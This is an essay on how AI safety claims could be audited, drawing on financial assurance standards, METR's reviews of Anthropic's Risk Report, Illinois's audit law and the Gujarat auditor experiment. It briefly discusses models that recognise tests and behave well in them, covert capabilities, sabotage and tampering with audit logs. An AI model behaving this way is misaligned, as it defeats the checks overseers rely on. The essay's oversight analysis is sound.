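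Leveson's favourite example is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme requires objective evidence for each requirement and gives its auditors the authority to hold a submarine in port. The navy has not lost a certified submarine since. But SUBSAFE covers only a few things, chiefly keeping water out of the hull and recovering if it gets in. Its record supports strict checks for a narrow, well-understood harm, but it is less clear how well such checks would work for an AI model with thousands of uses.

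Both sides lack good comparative evidence. Researchers could get some by planting flaws in safety cases, as engineers plant cracks in test pieces, and counting how many the reviewers find. They could tell half the reviewers to confirm the argument and the other half to find faults in it. If Leveson is right, the first group should miss more flaws.

### Two kinds of signature

International auditing standards distinguish two levels of assurance that an auditor can give about someone else's statement. Suppose the hospital states that the medication check ran on all of the roughly 31,000 doses it dispensed in March.

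| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor signs | Nothing we found suggests that the statement is materially wrong | In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects |
| Usual work | Interviews, and comparisons of totals to spot anything odd | Tests of controls and of individual records, with outside evidence where possible |
| Work on the harm check | Interview the staff and compare the number of look-ups with the number of doses | Match a random sample of doses to signed look-ups, and test who can change the log |

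"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the statement. The hospital and the auditor might agree that missing look-ups are material once they reach one dose in 1,000.

An auditor giving limited assurance would catch a large failure by comparing the total numbers of doses and look-ups. If the check had skipped 30% of doses, the log would contain only about 21,700 look-ups, and she would ask why. She would probably miss a program that ran the right number of look-ups but used yesterday's medicine lists. She would also miss 50 skipped doses, because ordinary corrections and cancelled orders could produce a gap of that size.

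For reasonable assurance, she could draw 3,000 doses at random and look for the server's signed reply to each. She has to draw them from the pharmacy's record of doses dispensed, because the look-up log leaves out any dose whose check was skipped. If she finds a valid reply for all 3,000, she can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about one in 1,000 doses went unchecked. She also has to make sure that the assistant and its vendor can't write to the server's log or use its signing key.

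The limited conclusion has the same form as the assistant's "none found". Its value depends on how likely the auditor's work was to reveal an error. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance has a standard figure for that likelihood, though reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, short of certainty. A physician who learns only that the check "has been audited" can't tell which level of assurance the auditor gave.

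Even the stronger opinion covers only whether the check ran. To support a statement that the check catches 90% of harmful interactions, the auditor would need to run planted prescriptions through it, preferably ones that she wrote herself and the vendor has never seen. A statement that next year's patients will not be harmed is a forecast, and auditing standards normally allow only limited assurance about a forecast's assumptions because there are no results yet to inspect.

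Auditors can also sign a list of facts with no overall conclusion, an arrangement called agreed-upon procedures. For example, an auditor could report that she selected 3,000 doses and found 2,996 signed look-ups. The reader then decides what the four missing look-ups mean. This arrangement may suit a new kind of system that has no agreed pass mark yet.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases and to let outsiders review them. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, so a reviewer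 can directly challenge whether the list is complete.

Four arguments support Claim 3, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its tests of how they behave. Each argument by itself supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them would make the case much stronger if they were independent, but they could fail together, as harm checks that share an error do. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine several of these arguments at once, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limitations.

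The evaluation group METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

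So METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. An auditor who found a company's evidence inadequate couldn't sign a positive opinion on its accounts, even if she believed they were right. METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long the conclusion holds. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, a more capable model needs a new argument, and Anthropic has released newer models since July.

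METR had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is the same mistake as printing "none found" when a look-up has failed.

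### What an auditor is allowed to see and publish

METR called the October review "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged a written argument without rerunning the tests or inspecting the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some of their methodology in response to Anthropic's comments.

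In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more access, including extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This possible crossing matters more than the agreement, because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

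Greater access made the findings harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

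Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this trust should be kept to a minimum. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing them is premature. An auditor needs a criterion, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can judge the risk and the quality of the investigators' work for themselves.

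This argument is strong for loss of control, where the claims are broad and the science is new, but it applies less to the claim that a look-up ran for every dose in March. An auditor can test that claim now, and the hospital could publish the results without revealing how the model works.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the third such state law, after those of California and New York. It is the first to require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*,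 2026).

Each developer must publish a framework that covers its assessment of catastrophic risks, its protective measures, its cybersecurity and the risks from its internal use of models. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor's task is to determine whether the developer follows its own stated protocols. This avoids Cotra's objection because the auditor has a well-defined criterion, but the developer writes that criterion. If the developer promises only that a senior manager will review the test results before each release, it can pass the audit with a record of the review meeting, even if the tests could not have found the danger. Haddon-Cave's complaint about "audits of process only" would apply to such an audit.

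The audit's scope is also narrow. If the hospital's assistant used a model from one of these developers, the audit would cover the developer's handling of catastrophic risks, but not drug interactions, the hospital's configuration of the check, or the assistant itself.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, so access doesn't depend only on the developer's goodwill. METR's experience suggests two tests of such rules. One is whether the auditor can choose which records and employees to examine, because a developer that chooses the sample can leave out evidence of skipped checks. The other is whether the published version identifies which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

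Competence may be harder to secure. An accounting firm knows how to draw a sample and check who can edit a log, but it may not know whether a test for sabotage would catch a model that recognises tests. A research group may have the opposite strengths. Even financial auditors, whose field is more than a century old, sometimes sign off after too little work. The US regulator that inspects auditors of public companies found in 2023 that in about 46% of the audits it examined, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions on at least one important point. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. No comparable body inspects the work of AI auditors. Regulators could start by giving them transcripts in which some checks were deliberately skipped and counting how many of the gaps they find. The NTSB recommended a similar test for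 inspectors who look for cracks.

Critics already dispute the independence of METR, the best-known assessor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

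METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it receives. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But a few critical reviews can't show what a reviewer would do if a harsh verdict might end its access. Gyges is right that a bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on randomly selected factories. They assigned auditors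 at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Still, Illinois has developers hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. The state could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund, and send a second team to repeat part of each audit.
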